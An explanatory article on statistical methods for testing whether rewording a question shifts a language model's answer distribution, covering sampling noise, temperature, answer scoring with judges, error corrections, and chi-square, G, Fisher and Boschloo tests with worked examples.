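# Testing whether rewording a question changes a language model's answer: statistical tests and sample sizes

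## Why two different answers do not show that the wording mattered

A large language model is a program that takes a text, such as a question, and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In ordinary use, the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. The same question can therefore get "yes" in one call and "no" in the next. So when someone rewords a question and gets a different answer, the rewording may not have caused the difference. This problem arises when people check whether a test score depends on incidental choices of phrasing, or when they audit a model for bias by editing one detail of a prompt.

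A phrasing is one exact wording of a question as sent to the model, and two phrasings of the same question are paraphrases of each other. A sample is one response to one phrasing, generated in a separate call. The answer distribution is the set of probabilities with which the model, at fixed settings, gives each possible answer to one phrasing. *Testing for LLM response differences* (2025) formalizes this by treating each response as a random draw and repeated queries with the same text as independent draws from one distribution. A shift is a difference between the answer distributions of two phrasings. Analysts have to infer shifts from samples, and the answer frequencies in any finite set of samples vary by chance, which is called sampling noise.

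The most important of the "fixed settings" is the temperature, a number by which the software divides the model's raw token scores before converting them to probabilities. A low temperature favours the more likely tokens. Suppose a model can answer only "yes" or "no", in one token, and the probability of "yes" is 60% at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, that probability rises to about 69%. At temperature 0, the software always takes the top token, so the answer is always "yes".

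Now take a yes/no question in two phrasings. An analyst draws 50 samples of each and gets "yes" 30 times under phrasing A and 40 times under phrasing B, so 60% against 80%. A common measure of the gap between two answer distributions is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. Here that is half of |0.6 − 0.8| + |0.4 − 0.2|, or 0.20, which for yes/no answers is just the difference in the probability of "yes". With more than two answers it can pick up more. If a rewording left "yes" at 60% but turned half of the 40% "no" answers into refusals, the distance would again be 0.20 although the "yes" rate had not moved. (The 0.20 between A and B is the observed distance; the true one may be smaller or larger.)

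### One answer per phrasing

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, describe a common approach as asking once, modifying the input, asking again and comparing the answers. They object that each answer is only one sample from a random process, so any difference could come from the randomness alone.

Suppose the wording makes no difference, and the model says "yes" 70% of the time under both phrasings. If we collect one answer to each phrasing, the two disagree when the first is "yes" and the second "no", or the reverse, which happens with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42%. Now suppose the wording does matter, and the model says "yes" 60% of the time under one phrasing and 80% under the other. The two answers then disagree with probability 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 44%. Reporting a wording effect whenever the answers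 differ is therefore nearly useless as a test, because it reports an effect almost as often when there is none as when there is a 20-point shift.

When many questions are asked this way, the share of answers that change is called the flip rate. Averaging over many questions makes this rate more precise, but it would still take thousands of pairs to distinguish 44% from 42%, and the analyst would have to know that 42% was the right figure to compare with.

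Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, worked out the general relation for yes/no outcomes. Write $p_A$ and $p_B$ for the chances of "yes". Two samples of the same phrasing disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, and two samples of different phrasings disagree with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[2p_A(1-p_A) + 2p_B(1-p_B)\big] + (p_B - p_A)^2.$$

The expected flip rate is the average of the rates at which each phrasing's answers differ when it is repeated, plus the square of the shift in the chance of a given answer. If that chance is 60% under phrasing A and 80% under phrasing B, repeated answers differ 48% of the time for A and 32% for B. These average to 40%, and the 20-point shift adds 0.2² = 4 points. A 10-point shift would add only one point. A flip rate no higher than the repeat-the-question rate is therefore no evidence that the edit had no effect, as Bellibatlu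 and colleagues note. The problem is slightly worse if the analyst measures repeatability only on the original phrasing, which is the natural thing to do. A's own rate of 48% is above the 44% between A and B, so the rewording would appear to have made the answers steadier.

The flip rate mainly loses the direction of the changes. If the true chance of "yes" is 60% under phrasing A and 80% under phrasing B, 12% of pairs go from "yes" under A to "no" under B, and 32% go the other way. If the chance is 70% under both phrasings, 21% go each way. Subtracting the two percentages gives the exact shift, which is 20 points in the first case and zero in the second. The flip rate adds them instead, giving 44% and 42%.

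Self-disagreement like that in these sums occurs in real models. Bellibatlu and colleagues gave a clinical agent (a language model that triages a patient, orders tests and prescribes in successive steps) the same sixteen synthetic cases ten times, changing nothing, and recorded six yes/no decisions per case. With one model, pairs of runs disagreed 8.7% of the time. Across six models, the rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and neither size nor vendor explained the ranking. For the model with the 8.7% rate, 75 of the 96 combinations of case and decision came out the same way in all ten runs, so all of the disagreement came from the other 21.

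Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and 14.9% of a model's answers changed. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, 14.1% changed, and they could not distinguish the difference between the two rates from chance. This weakens the claim that the model is especially sensitive to gender. It does not show that paraphrasing matters, because neither rate measures how often the answers would have changed with no edit. For another dataset, they also estimated the no-edit rate by sampling the unchanged prompt repeatedly. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) reports that reordering the options of multiple-choice questions changed a closed model's answers about as often as asking again with the options in the same order.

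Free-text answers need a similarity score in place of agreement, but the same reasoning applies. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 20 responses to each of 150 prompts (30 originals with four paraphrases each) from 42 models. Average similarity was 0.821 among responses to the same original prompt and 0.781 between responses to an original and responses to its paraphrases. The researchers took this as a sign that responses were relatively consistent. That may be right, but a small gap in average similarity is weak evidence that the shift is small. If the chance of a yes is 60% under one phrasing and 80% under the other, average agreement is 60% within a phrasing and 56% across the two, so a 20-point shift produces a gap of only 0.04. The two studies' scales are not comparable, so the matching gaps are a coincidence, but the example shows that averages over pairs can be insensitive to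 a shift in answers.

Setting the temperature to 0 mostly doesn't solve this problem. If the chances of "yes" at temperature 1 are 60% under one phrasing and 80% under the other, a one-token answer at temperature 0 is "yes" under both every time, which hides the 20-point difference. Chances of 49% and 51% would instead produce opposite answers every time. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, unless the aim is to study the model's behaviour at the lower temperature. Temperature 0 also doesn't reliably remove the noise. It did so for three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own machine, but a model they reached through a commercial service still gave different answers to the same prompt in 22 of 960 comparisons.

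### What 30 against 40 can establish

Fifty samples per phrasing are enough to calculate a standard error, which is roughly how far an estimate would typically land from the true value if the sampling were repeated many times. For a share $\hat{p}$ of "yes" answers among $n$ independent samples, the standard error is $\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/n}$, which gives 0.069 for phrasing A and 0.057 for phrasing B. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, 0.089. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors from the observed difference of 0.20 gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.025 to 0.375.

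So the data are compatible with a shift of under 3 points and with one of 37. The "95%" means that over many repetitions, 95% of intervals built this way would contain the true shift, provided the assumptions behind them hold. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that it is not the probability that this particular interval contains the true shift. The systematic review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* found that people make fewer mistakes with intervals than with significance tests, but that many still overstate the certainty an interval offers.

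A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, the claim it tries to reject, which here is that A and B have the same answer distribution. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis and the test's other assumptions were true. For example, if both phrasings had a 70% chance of "yes", two batches of 50 would differ by ten or more "yes" answers about 4% of the time. The usual tests give p-values between roughly 0.03 and 0.05 for a difference of ten at this rate. That 4% is not the probability that the wording makes no difference. Wasserstein and Lazar (2016) list this reading among the errors to avoid in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, the American Statistical Association's guidance. A p-value also depends on the test's other assumptions, including that the samples are independent, so a small one may result from badly collected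 data.

By convention, analysts report a shift when the p-value is at most 0.05. This fixes the false-positive rate, the probability of reporting a shift when the null hypothesis is true, at about 5%. Power is the probability of reporting a shift of a stated size when it exists. If the true chances are 60% and 80%, 50 samples per phrasing give a power of about 60%. By comparison, the one-answer method has a false-positive rate of 42% and a power of 44%. Even with 50 samples per phrasing, an exact repeat of the experiment would miss the same shift about four times in ten.

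A non-significant result would not show that the phrasings are equivalent. Suppose the analyst had stopped at 10 samples each and got 6 and 8 "yes" answers. The observed difference is still 0.20, but the standard error is now 0.20 and the interval runs from about −0.19 to 0.59. The difference would not be significant on any test, and the data would be consistent with either no shift or a very large one. Citing earlier work, Halsey (2025) reports in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* that around half of scientific papers misreport a non-significant result as the absence of an effect. To claim that the phrasings are nearly equal, an analyst has to state beforehand how large a shift would be negligible, and then show that the data exclude anything larger.

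### Three questions that studies confuse

All of this concerns whether the model answers phrasing A differently from phrasing B. Fifty sampled answers to each phrasing can help answer that question, but they don't show how the model would respond to a third wording. Researchers who study wording often have broader questions, which need different data.

An analyst may want to know whether phrasings of this question differ in general. Wordings A and B are then a sample of two from all the ways to ask it, so the analyst needs more phrasings. Another thousand answers to A and B would add almost nothing. The result affects how to interpret a model's uncertainty. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mapping from Meaning* that if equivalent prompts produce very different answer distributions, the spread of answers to one prompt may not reflect the model's uncertainty about what the prompt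 means.

Adding more wordings does not solve this problem if the model answers each one only once. *Inverse-Free Wilson Loops for Transformers* (2025) includes a demonstration in which the user asks a multiple-choice question in six wordings, once each, and scores robustness as the fraction of answers that match the majority. Suppose wording has no effect on a model, and it picks the right option 90% of the time under every wording. It will give six right answers only 53% of the time (0.9⁶), and otherwise it will almost always score below full marks. A model that is always right under three wordings but only 80% reliable under the other three is affected by wording, and it gives six right answers 51% of the time (0.8³). The score can hardly distinguish the two models. The instructions also keep all six messages in one thread, where earlier answers can influence later ones.

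Researchers can also test whether rewording shifts the average answer across many questions. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) used a model to paraphrase 285 prompts about whether to attend first to a living being or to an object, kept the 262 paraphrases that passed the researchers' checks, and sampled each four times. Across four models, the study detected no statistically reliable shift in how often the living being came first. This result concerns only the average, which would also have stayed the same if half the prompts had moved up by 20 points and half had moved down by 20.

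Opposite effects do seem to cancel out in practice. In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) paraphrased a benchmark of social stereotypes in five controlled ways. One model's overall accuracy fell by only 0.12% in relative terms, but it rose by 1.92% when the text became more formal and fell by 1.6% when synonyms replaced some words. For another model, switching between active and passive voice cut accuracy by 7.34% on questions about disability and raised it by 3.1% on questions about sexual orientation. Chance may explain part of this last difference, because accuracy is noisier on smaller subsets.

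One answer per phrasing can be enough only for detecting an average shift across many independent questions. An analyst can count how many answers changed from "yes" to "no" and how many changed the other way. If no question's answer distribution shifted, each changed answer was equally likely to go in either direction, so a clear imbalance is evidence of an average shift. As Bellibatlu and colleagues explain, measuring the shift for any one question still requires repeated samples of that question under both phrasings.

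## Collecting the answers and sorting them into categories

The confidence interval for 30 against 40 "yes" answers assumes that the 100 samples are independent, that the two batches differ only in wording, and that every answer is in the right category. Whether these assumptions hold depends on how the analyst sends the questions and sorts the replies.

### Drawing the samples

The analyst first fixes the exact text of both phrasings and checks that they ask the same thing. If a paraphrase accidentally adds a condition, any shift in the answers may be due to that condition rather than the rewording. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* checked separately whether each paraphrase kept the meaning, kept the task's constraints, read as natural English and really changed the wording. The researchers then read 50 of the paraphrases themselves.

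Every phrasing has to be tested on the same model version, so it is safer to request a dated version than a name that always points to the newest release. The temperature, system prompt, tool access and maximum reply length must also match. The length limit is easy to overlook, but if one phrasing draws longer replies, more of them will be cut off before the answer.

Instructions about the reply's format are also part of the phrasing. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) reports that asking for structured output changes which of several valid answers a model gives, even when no software enforces the format. An analyst who adds "reply in JSON" (a machine-readable format) to make the replies easier to process should add it to both phrasings, and should not assume that the test result holds for prompts without it.

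Separate calls may not give independent samples, even when each omits earlier messages. Some services accept a seed, a number that fixes the random draws, and sending the same seed 50 times may return the same answer 50 times. A response cache causes the same problem by storing a reply and returning it whenever an identical request arrives. If the stored reply were "yes" for A and "no" for B, the count of "yes" answers would be 50 for A and 0 for B even if the wording had no effect. Researchers can prevent this by varying the seed and switching off caches, and can check for it by looking for long replies that match word for word.

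The order of the calls also matters. Suppose an analyst collects 50 answers to wording A on Monday and 50 to wording B on Tuesday, and overnight the provider updates the model, raising its chance of "yes" from 60% to 80% under both wordings. The expected counts of "yes" are then 30 for A and 40 for B, the same as if the wording had caused a 20-point shift. To avoid this, the analyst can send the calls in pairs, one for each wording, and toss a coin to decide which goes first. An update halfway through would then leave both wordings with a "yes" rate near 70%.

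The hardware causes smaller disturbances. A server usually processes several prompts together, which changes the order of the arithmetic and therefore the rounding. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran identical prompts 50 times on four kinds of processor and recorded the token probabilities. About 90% of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01 percentage points, but roughly 1% varied by as much as 5 points, and the variation grew with the number of prompts processed together. Interleaving the two phrasings spreads this variation across both.

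### When token probabilities can replace samples

If the model answers in a single token, the analyst may not need to sample. Some services report the probability of each likely next token, and Miller recommends using these probabilities where possible because they remove the sampling noise. If the reported probability of "yes" is 0.60 under A and 0.80 under B, the analyst can measure the 20-point shift with two calls. With 50 samples per phrasing, the analyst could only place the shift between 2.5 and 37.5 points. The analyst has to add up the probabilities of all the tokens that count as "yes" (with and without a capital letter, for example), convert the result to the temperature under study, and record the remaining probability as "other".

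The hardware variation matters more here because it affects mid-range probabilities most. Fu and colleagues explain that rounding changes the raw token scores by similar amounts everywhere, but converting the scores to probabilities shrinks the change near 0 and 1. With two possible tokens, a change of 0.1 in the gap between their scores moves a probability of 0.60 by about 2.4 percentage points and a probability of 0.99 by only 0.1 points. Repeating the reading a few times and averaging the results is therefore worthwhile.

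This shortcut fails if the model reasons before it answers. The chance of "yes" is then an average over all the reasoning texts $r$ that the model might write:

$$P(\text{yes}) = \sum_r P(r)\,P(\text{yes}\mid r).$$

Suppose a model reasons in writing before it answers, 60% of the reasoning texts it generates lead to "yes", and the answer is nearly certain once the reasoning is written. The probability of "yes" just before the answer will then be about 0.99 in 60% of calls and about 0.01 in the rest. Measuring this probability in one call gives little more information than sampling one answer, so the analyst still has to sample the reasoning many times.

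Even when a model answers without reasoning first, the first token can be a poor guide to the full reply. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token probabilities heavily misrepresented the text answers of models trained to follow instructions, especially on sensitive topics where refusals were likely. The probabilities were also more sensitive than the text answers to the prompt's format. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that models generally scored better on a large multiple-choice test when graded on their text answers rather than on first-token probabilities. Both studies are old for this field, but checking a current model takes little compute. If the reported probability of "yes" is 0.60, then 50 full replies should contain between about 23 and 37 "yes" answers.

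Benchmark software often uses log-likelihood scoring, which computes the probability the model assigns to each answer option's text and picks the option with the highest, so the result depends on how the options are worded. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) instead scored each option by its best paraphrase, which narrowed the gaps between language versions of ARC, a set of school science questions, by 1.5 to 2.5 points.

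### Refusals and unreadable replies

Sampled replies to a yes/no question need at least four categories: "yes", "no", refusal and unreadable. A refusal is part of the model's behaviour, so a change in the refusal rate is a real shift. An unreadable reply may contain a clear answer that the analyst's script missed.

Suppose the model answers "yes" 70% of the time under both phrasings, A and B, but the script finds the answer in 95% of replies to A and only 75% of replies to B. If the script counts the remaining replies as "no", it will record 66.5% "yes" for A and 52.5% for B. This 14-point difference comes entirely from the script, and with 500 samples per phrasing it would be statistically significant almost every time.

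Discarding the unreadable replies works only if the script misses "yes" and "no" answers equally often. If "no" answers to B tend to come with an explanation, the script might miss 40% of them but only 10% of the "yes" answers. If the true "yes" rate were 70%, then 78% of the remaining replies would be "yes".

The share of replies that a script can read can differ greatly between paraphrases. Maiti and Chowdhury (2026), in *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, asked eight small open models to sort 4,000 news articles into four categories and reply in JSON. They ran a base prompt and three paraphrases three times each. For Llama-3-8B, a script could extract valid JSON from 94.7% of replies to the base prompt but only 14.8% of replies to one paraphrase. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rates were 98.6% and 31.2%. But when the researchers looked for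 a category name anywhere in the text, Qwen's labels agreed between those two prompts for 94% of articles. In one typical failure, the label was right and the only error was missing brackets around a list.

Another model, Olmo-3-7B, often changed its label even without rewording. Its label stayed the same across three runs of the base prompt for only 34% of articles. It gave the same label under the base prompt and a paraphrase for 20% to 35% of articles.

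Liu and Meng (2026), in *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, studied prompts that require a bare label or a single choice. They wrote five variants of each of 150 queries and tested them on five compact models. The models often replied to the variants in conversational prose, even at temperature 0, and the type of task predicted this better than the choice of model did. They report that about 22% of the replies to variants of these prompts contained the correct label and about 78% fell outside the set of allowed answers. These figures add up to 100%, with no separate share for replies that name a wrong option, so the 78% may include some ordinary wrong answers. Either way, a script that accepts only exact matches would misjudge many of these replies.

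Abandoned answers should also be recorded in a separate column. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) examined problems that a model solved in their original form but failed after a rewrite. It classed a failure as a collapse if the new reply was under 200 characters or less than a quarter as long as the original reply. With one kind of confusing renaming, collapses made up 63% of one model's failures. An analyst who counted them as ordinary wrong answers would blame bad reasoning for most of the failures, although the model had abandoned those answers.

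### How scoring errors change a shift

A script or a judge (a second language model that classifies the replies) will sometimes get a readable answer wrong. Its sensitivity, $se$, is the share of true "yes" answers that it marks "yes", and its specificity, $sp$, is the share of true "no" answers that it marks "no". If the true "yes" rate is $p$, the recorded rate is

$$r = se\,p + (1-sp)(1-p) = (se+sp-1)\,p + (1-sp),$$

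a relationship set out in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026). When both phrasings have the same $se$ and $sp$, the last term cancels in the comparison, and the recorded shift is the true shift times $(se+sp-1)$.

With a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90, the recorded shift is 0.85 times the true shift. True rates of 60% and 80% become recorded rates of 61% and 78%, so a 20-point shift is recorded as 17 points. The sample size needed to detect a shift is roughly proportional to one over the shift squared, so the analyst needs about 38% more samples (1/0.85² ≈ 1.38). Error rates that are the same for both wordings therefore make a real shift harder to detect, but they can't create a shift where none exists.

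Unequal error rates can create a false difference between two phrasings. In the example where the script missed 5% of answers to phrasing A and 25% of answers to phrasing B, its sensitivity was 0.95 for A and 0.75 for B, and the results showed a shift that did not exist. Collecting more samples makes such a false result look more certain without correcting it.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, measured how much the choice of scoring method matters. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. For five of the benchmarks they compared a model judge with an automatic method, which was log-likelihood scoring for multiple choice and fixed matching rules for free answers. On the harder part of ARC, the accuracy of one small model, Gemma-2, ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under log-likelihood scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points.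 With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points around a mean of 90%. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the judge's scores. That must be a mistake, because twelve scores with that standard deviation can't span more than about 2.5 points.)

Rankings also became steadier, though not on every benchmark. For the four open models, the average correlation between the rankings under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on this test, but only from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. On a mathematics benchmark, where the matching rules could recognize equivalent formulas, both methods gave a correlation of 0.96, so good rules can evidently do as well as a judge.

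Hua and colleagues conclude that much reported sensitivity to prompts comes from the scoring. Their results show that scoring can produce very large false differences. But on the multiple-choice tests, one scoring method used option probabilities and the other used generated text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scoring. The judge can also add variation. The accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash had a standard deviation across templates of 0.5 points when GPT-4o-mini was the judge and 2 points when Gemini judged itself. Results on individual questions varied more than the averages. When people marked Gemma-2's answers to 50 GPQA questions, the verdict was the same under all 12 templates for only 52% of the questions.

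### Grouping free-text answers

Open questions have no ready-made categories. A common solution is to show a judge two answers at a time, ask whether they mean the same, and put equivalent answers in one group. (Tests that compare numerical representations of the texts can avoid categories altogether.)

The judge may match "take the job" with "take the job if the pay is fair", and match that second answer with "take it only if the pay is excellent", but reject a match between the first and the third. All three answers belong in one group if an answer can join by matching any one member, but not if every pair in a group has to match. If the software compares each new answer only with the first member of each existing group, the result depends on which answer came first. The analyst has to choose the grouping rule before looking at the results.

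Merging groups of answers whenever one pair matches is risky when there are many answers. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to decide whether pairs of review comments were similar, and measured a specificity of 0.968 against hand labels, meaning that the judge wrongly matched about 3% of dissimilar pairs. A set of 100 answers forms 4,950 pairs. If all 100 answers were different and errors occurred at random at that rate, the judge would create about 158 false matches, enough to join around 95 of the answers into one group.

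The judge should group the answers to phrasings A and B together, in shuffled order and without seeing which phrasing produced each answer. If it forms groups from the answers to A and then tries to fit the answers to B into them, the answers to B will end up in leftover groups more often, even if the model behaves the same under both phrasings. Grouping each phrasing's answers separately is no better, because the judge may draw finer distinctions in one batch than in the other.

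If the replies to A and B come from the same distribution, a judge that sorts the pooled replies without knowing which phrasing produced them can't systematically favour one phrasing, even if the judge is inaccurate. Its errors only make real shifts harder to detect. This protection is weaker when the wording changes the style of the replies but not their meaning, because replies often echo the question and the judge may sort them by phrasing even without labels.

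### Correcting the counts

With 50 samples per phrasing, the best remedy is to have a person read all 100 replies, again shuffled and with the phrasing hidden. Corrections become useful when there are thousands of replies and a person can label only some of them.

The Rogan–Gladen estimator, which comes from epidemiology, solves the equation for the recorded rate backwards:

$$\hat p = \frac{r + sp - 1}{se + sp - 1}.$$

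If the recorded rate is 61%, the sensitivity 0.95 and the specificity 0.90, the corrected rate is (0.61 + 0.90 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.51/0.85, or 60%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this estimator for model judges, with sensitivity and specificity estimated from hand-labelled replies.

The correction restores the size of the shift but not the lost precision. With $n$ scored replies, plus a separate hand-labelled set of $m_1$ true "yes" and $m_0$ true "no" answers, the variance is approximately

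$$\frac{1}{(se+sp-1)^2}\left[\frac{r(1-r)}{n} + \hat p^2\,\frac{se(1-se)}{m_1} + (1-\hat p)^2\,\frac{sp(1-sp)}{m_0}\right].$$

With 2,000 replies to phrasing A and 100 hand-labelled answers of each kind, the standard error of the corrected rate is about 0.025, compared with 0.011 if a person had labelled all 2,000 replies correctly. Most of the extra uncertainty comes from the small hand-labelled set, so another 2,000 replies would barely help. The study of AI reviewers accounted for this uncertainty by redrawing both its papers and its judge's error rates at random 10,000 times and recomputing the corrected rate each time.

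Each phrasing needs its own hand-labelled subset. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that, in comparisons between models, sharing one set of error rates can bias the result if the judge's errors differ between the models. The same applies to comparisons between phrasings. For example, the script with sensitivities of 0.95 and 0.75 recorded rates of 66.5% and 52.5% when the true rate was 70% for both phrasings. Dividing each recorded rate by its own sensitivity gives 70% for both. Dividing both by the average sensitivity, 0.85, gives 78% and 62%, which widens the false shift from 14 points to more than 16.

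In another method, prediction-powered inference, the analyst takes the judge's "yes" rate over all the replies to a phrasing and adds the average difference (human label minus judge label) in a random subset of replies to the same phrasing. Suppose the judge marks 61% of 2,000 replies to A as "yes". In another 200 replies, which a person also labels, the judge wrongly marks 8 as "yes" and 6 as "no". The adjustment is (6 − 8)/200, or −1 point, which gives 60%. The standard error is about 0.022, compared with 0.035 for the 200 hand labels alone. The judge's error rates don't have to be constant, but the subset must be random. If the analyst labels only the replies that look doubtful, the adjustment will be wrong.

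Both corrections assume that the human labels are correct, but those labels are sometimes unreliable. On questions about long stories, Hua and colleagues' three annotators had an agreement score of only 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The judge's agreement with their majority verdict was 0.67.

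## Comparing counts of answers with chi-square, G and exact tests

Once every reply has a category, the analyst can enter the counts in a table with one row for each phrasing and one column for each answer.

| | "Yes" | "No" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrasing A | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Phrasing B | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Both | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Under the null hypothesis, A and B have the same answer distribution, and the best estimate of its "yes" rate is the pooled 70%. We would expect 35 "yes" and 15 "no" answers in each row. Every count in the table is 5 away from its expected value, and the tests differ in how they turn these gaps into a p-value. They all treat the samples as independent, so their p-values can be badly wrong if the table pools answers to several questions.

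### Four p-values from one table

Pearson's chi-square test squares the gap between each observed count $O$ and its expected count $E$, divides by $E$, and adds up the results:

$$X^2=\sum\frac{(O-E)^2}{E}=\frac{25}{35}+\frac{25}{15}+\frac{25}{35}+\frac{25}{15}=4.76.$$

If the null hypothesis is true and the samples are large, this statistic approximately follows the chi-square distribution. For a table with two rows and two columns, 5% of the distribution lies above 3.84 and 2.9% lies above 4.76, so the p-value is 0.029.

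The G-test measures the same gaps with logarithms:

$$G=2\sum O\ln\frac{O}{E}=2\left(30\ln\tfrac{30}{35}+20\ln\tfrac{20}{15}+40\ln\tfrac{40}{35}+10\ln\tfrac{10}{15}\right)=4.83.$$

The same curve gives a p-value of 0.028. Dividing G by twice the number of samples gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the observed distributions, which measures the size of the shift. Pearson's statistic and G are nearly equal when the gaps between observed and expected counts are small relative to the expected counts.

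Yates's correction adjusts for using a smooth chi-square curve to approximate counts, which are whole numbers. It reduces the gap between each observed and expected count by 0.5 before squaring, from 5 to 4.5, which lowers Pearson's statistic to 3.86 and raises the p-value to 0.0495.

Fisher's exact test doesn't use the curve. It takes the 70 "yes" and 30 "no" answers as given and asks how often a random division into two batches of 50 would be at least as uneven as the real one. The probability that A's batch gets exactly $x$ of the "yes" answers is

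$$P(x)=\frac{\binom{50}{x}\binom{50}{70-x}}{\binom{100}{70}}.$$

For $x=30$ this probability is 1.65%, and adding the probabilities for all smaller values of $x$ brings the total to 2.43%. The two-sided test also counts the equally unlikely divisions where A gets 40 or more, so the p-value is 0.049.

All four results fall below 0.05, but two of them only just. If phrasing A had produced one more "yes", they would have disagreed about significance:

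| Test | p-value for 30 against 40 | p-value for 31 against 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.029 | 0.047 |
| G | 0.028 | 0.046 |
| Pearson with Yates's correction | 0.0495 | 0.078 |
| Fisher | 0.049 | 0.077 |

With counts of 31 and 40, an analyst could report Pearson's test if they hoped to find a wording effect, or Fisher's if they hoped to find none. Running several tests and keeping the smallest p-value also raises the false-positive rate above that of any single test. The analyst therefore has to choose the test and its software settings before seeing the counts. For example, SciPy, a Python library, applies Yates's correction to two-by-two tables by default.

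### Why Fisher's test is cautious

The false-positive rate of Fisher's test never exceeds the stated level and is usually well below it. Suppose each phrasing is sampled 50 times and the two batches contain 71 "yes" answers in total. The possible p-values nearest to 0.05 are then 0.027 (for 30 against 41) and 0.077 (for 31 against 40), so a test at the 5% level gives a false positive only 2.7% of the time. Across all possible totals, when both phrasings have a 70% chance of "yes", Fisher's test with 50 samples per phrasing falsely reports a shift about 3% of the time, compared with about 5% for Pearson's uncorrected test. With 10 samples per phrasing, the rates fall to about 1.2% and 3.7%. Statisticians call a test like Fisher's conservative. Because it rejects less often, it also has less power, which means it misses more real shifts.

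The problem comes from treating the total number of "yes" answers as fixed. The analyst chooses to draw 50 samples of each phrasing, but the number of "yes" answers depends on the model. Some statisticians defend the assumption because the total carries almost no information about whether the phrasings differ. But it leaves the test with fewer possible p-values, and tests that don't assume a fixed total can still guarantee that the false-positive rate stays within the chosen limit.

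Boschloo's test is one of these. The analyst

1. computes Fisher's p-value for every possible pair of "yes" counts, which for two batches of 50 means 51 × 51 = 2,601 tables;
2. assumes some common chance of "yes" for both phrasings and adds up the probabilities of all tables whose Fisher p-value is no larger than the observed one;
3. repeats the sum for every common chance between 0 and 1, and takes the largest result as the p-value.

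For 30 against 40, the largest result is about 0.035, which occurs when the common chance is 50%. Barnard's test follows the same steps but ranks the tables differently. Barnard's original method builds the ranking one table at a time. A common modern version ranks the tables by Pearson's statistic and also gives about 0.035 here. According to R Documentation's *Unconditional Exact Tests for 2x2 Tables with Independent Samples*, Boschloo's test is always more powerful than Fisher's.

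Lydersen (2018), in *Analysis of 2x2 contingency tables*, gives a medical example in which the choice of test decides whether a difference is significant at the 0.05 level. Among children treated for cardiac arrest, 1 of 34 on a high dose of epinephrine was alive after 24 hours, against 7 of 34 on the standard dose. Fisher's test gave a p-value of 0.054, and a test of Barnard's type gave 0.028. Lydersen also describes a simpler adjustment, the mid-p-value, which counts only half the probability of the observed table. For 30 against 40, this lowers Fisher's p-value from 0.049 to 0.032. The mid-p test's false-positive rate can exceed the stated rate, but seldom by much.

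LibreTexts' *Fisher's Exact Test* recommends Fisher's test for fewer than 1,000 total observations because it is more accurate than chi-square or G when expected counts are small. That is a good reason to prefer an exact test, but not to prefer Fisher's over Boschloo's, now that a computer can run either on two batches of 50.

An analyst can check any of these tests by comparing two batches of answers to the same phrasing. *Testing for LLM response differences* did this with Fisher's test and a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The researchers asked the model whether the statistician RA Fisher was great. They compared the question with itself and with a reworded version, running each comparison 100 times at each of several sample sizes. At large sample sizes, the p-values for the reworded version differed dramatically from those for the repeated question. With 168,700 samples of each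 phrasing, the "yes" rates were about 87% and 95%. The researchers attribute the difference to writing "R.A." with dots, but in one place they quote the second question as ending in "a great man", so the dots may not have been the only change.

### Three or more answers, three or more phrasings

Pearson's test and the G-test also work for larger tables, but the chi-square curve depends on the table's degrees of freedom. This is the number of cells that can vary freely once the row and column totals are fixed. A table with $R$ phrasings and $K$ answers has $(R-1)(K-1)$ degrees of freedom, or $K-1$ when there are two phrasings. The 5% cutoff rises from 3.84 with one degree of freedom to 5.99 with two and 7.81 with three.

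Suppose we ask a model in two wordings how a traveller should get to the airport:

| | Train | Taxi | Bus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording 1 | 30 | 15 | 5 | 50 |
| Wording 2 | 30 | 5 | 15 | 50 |

"Train" is the most common answer under both wordings, with a 60% share each time, so a study that recorded only the most common answer would find no change. But the counts for "taxi" and "bus" differ between wordings. Each of these four counts is 5 away from its expected value of 10, so Pearson's statistic is 4 × 25/10 = 10. With two degrees of freedom, the p-value is 0.007, which is strong evidence that the distribution of answers changed.

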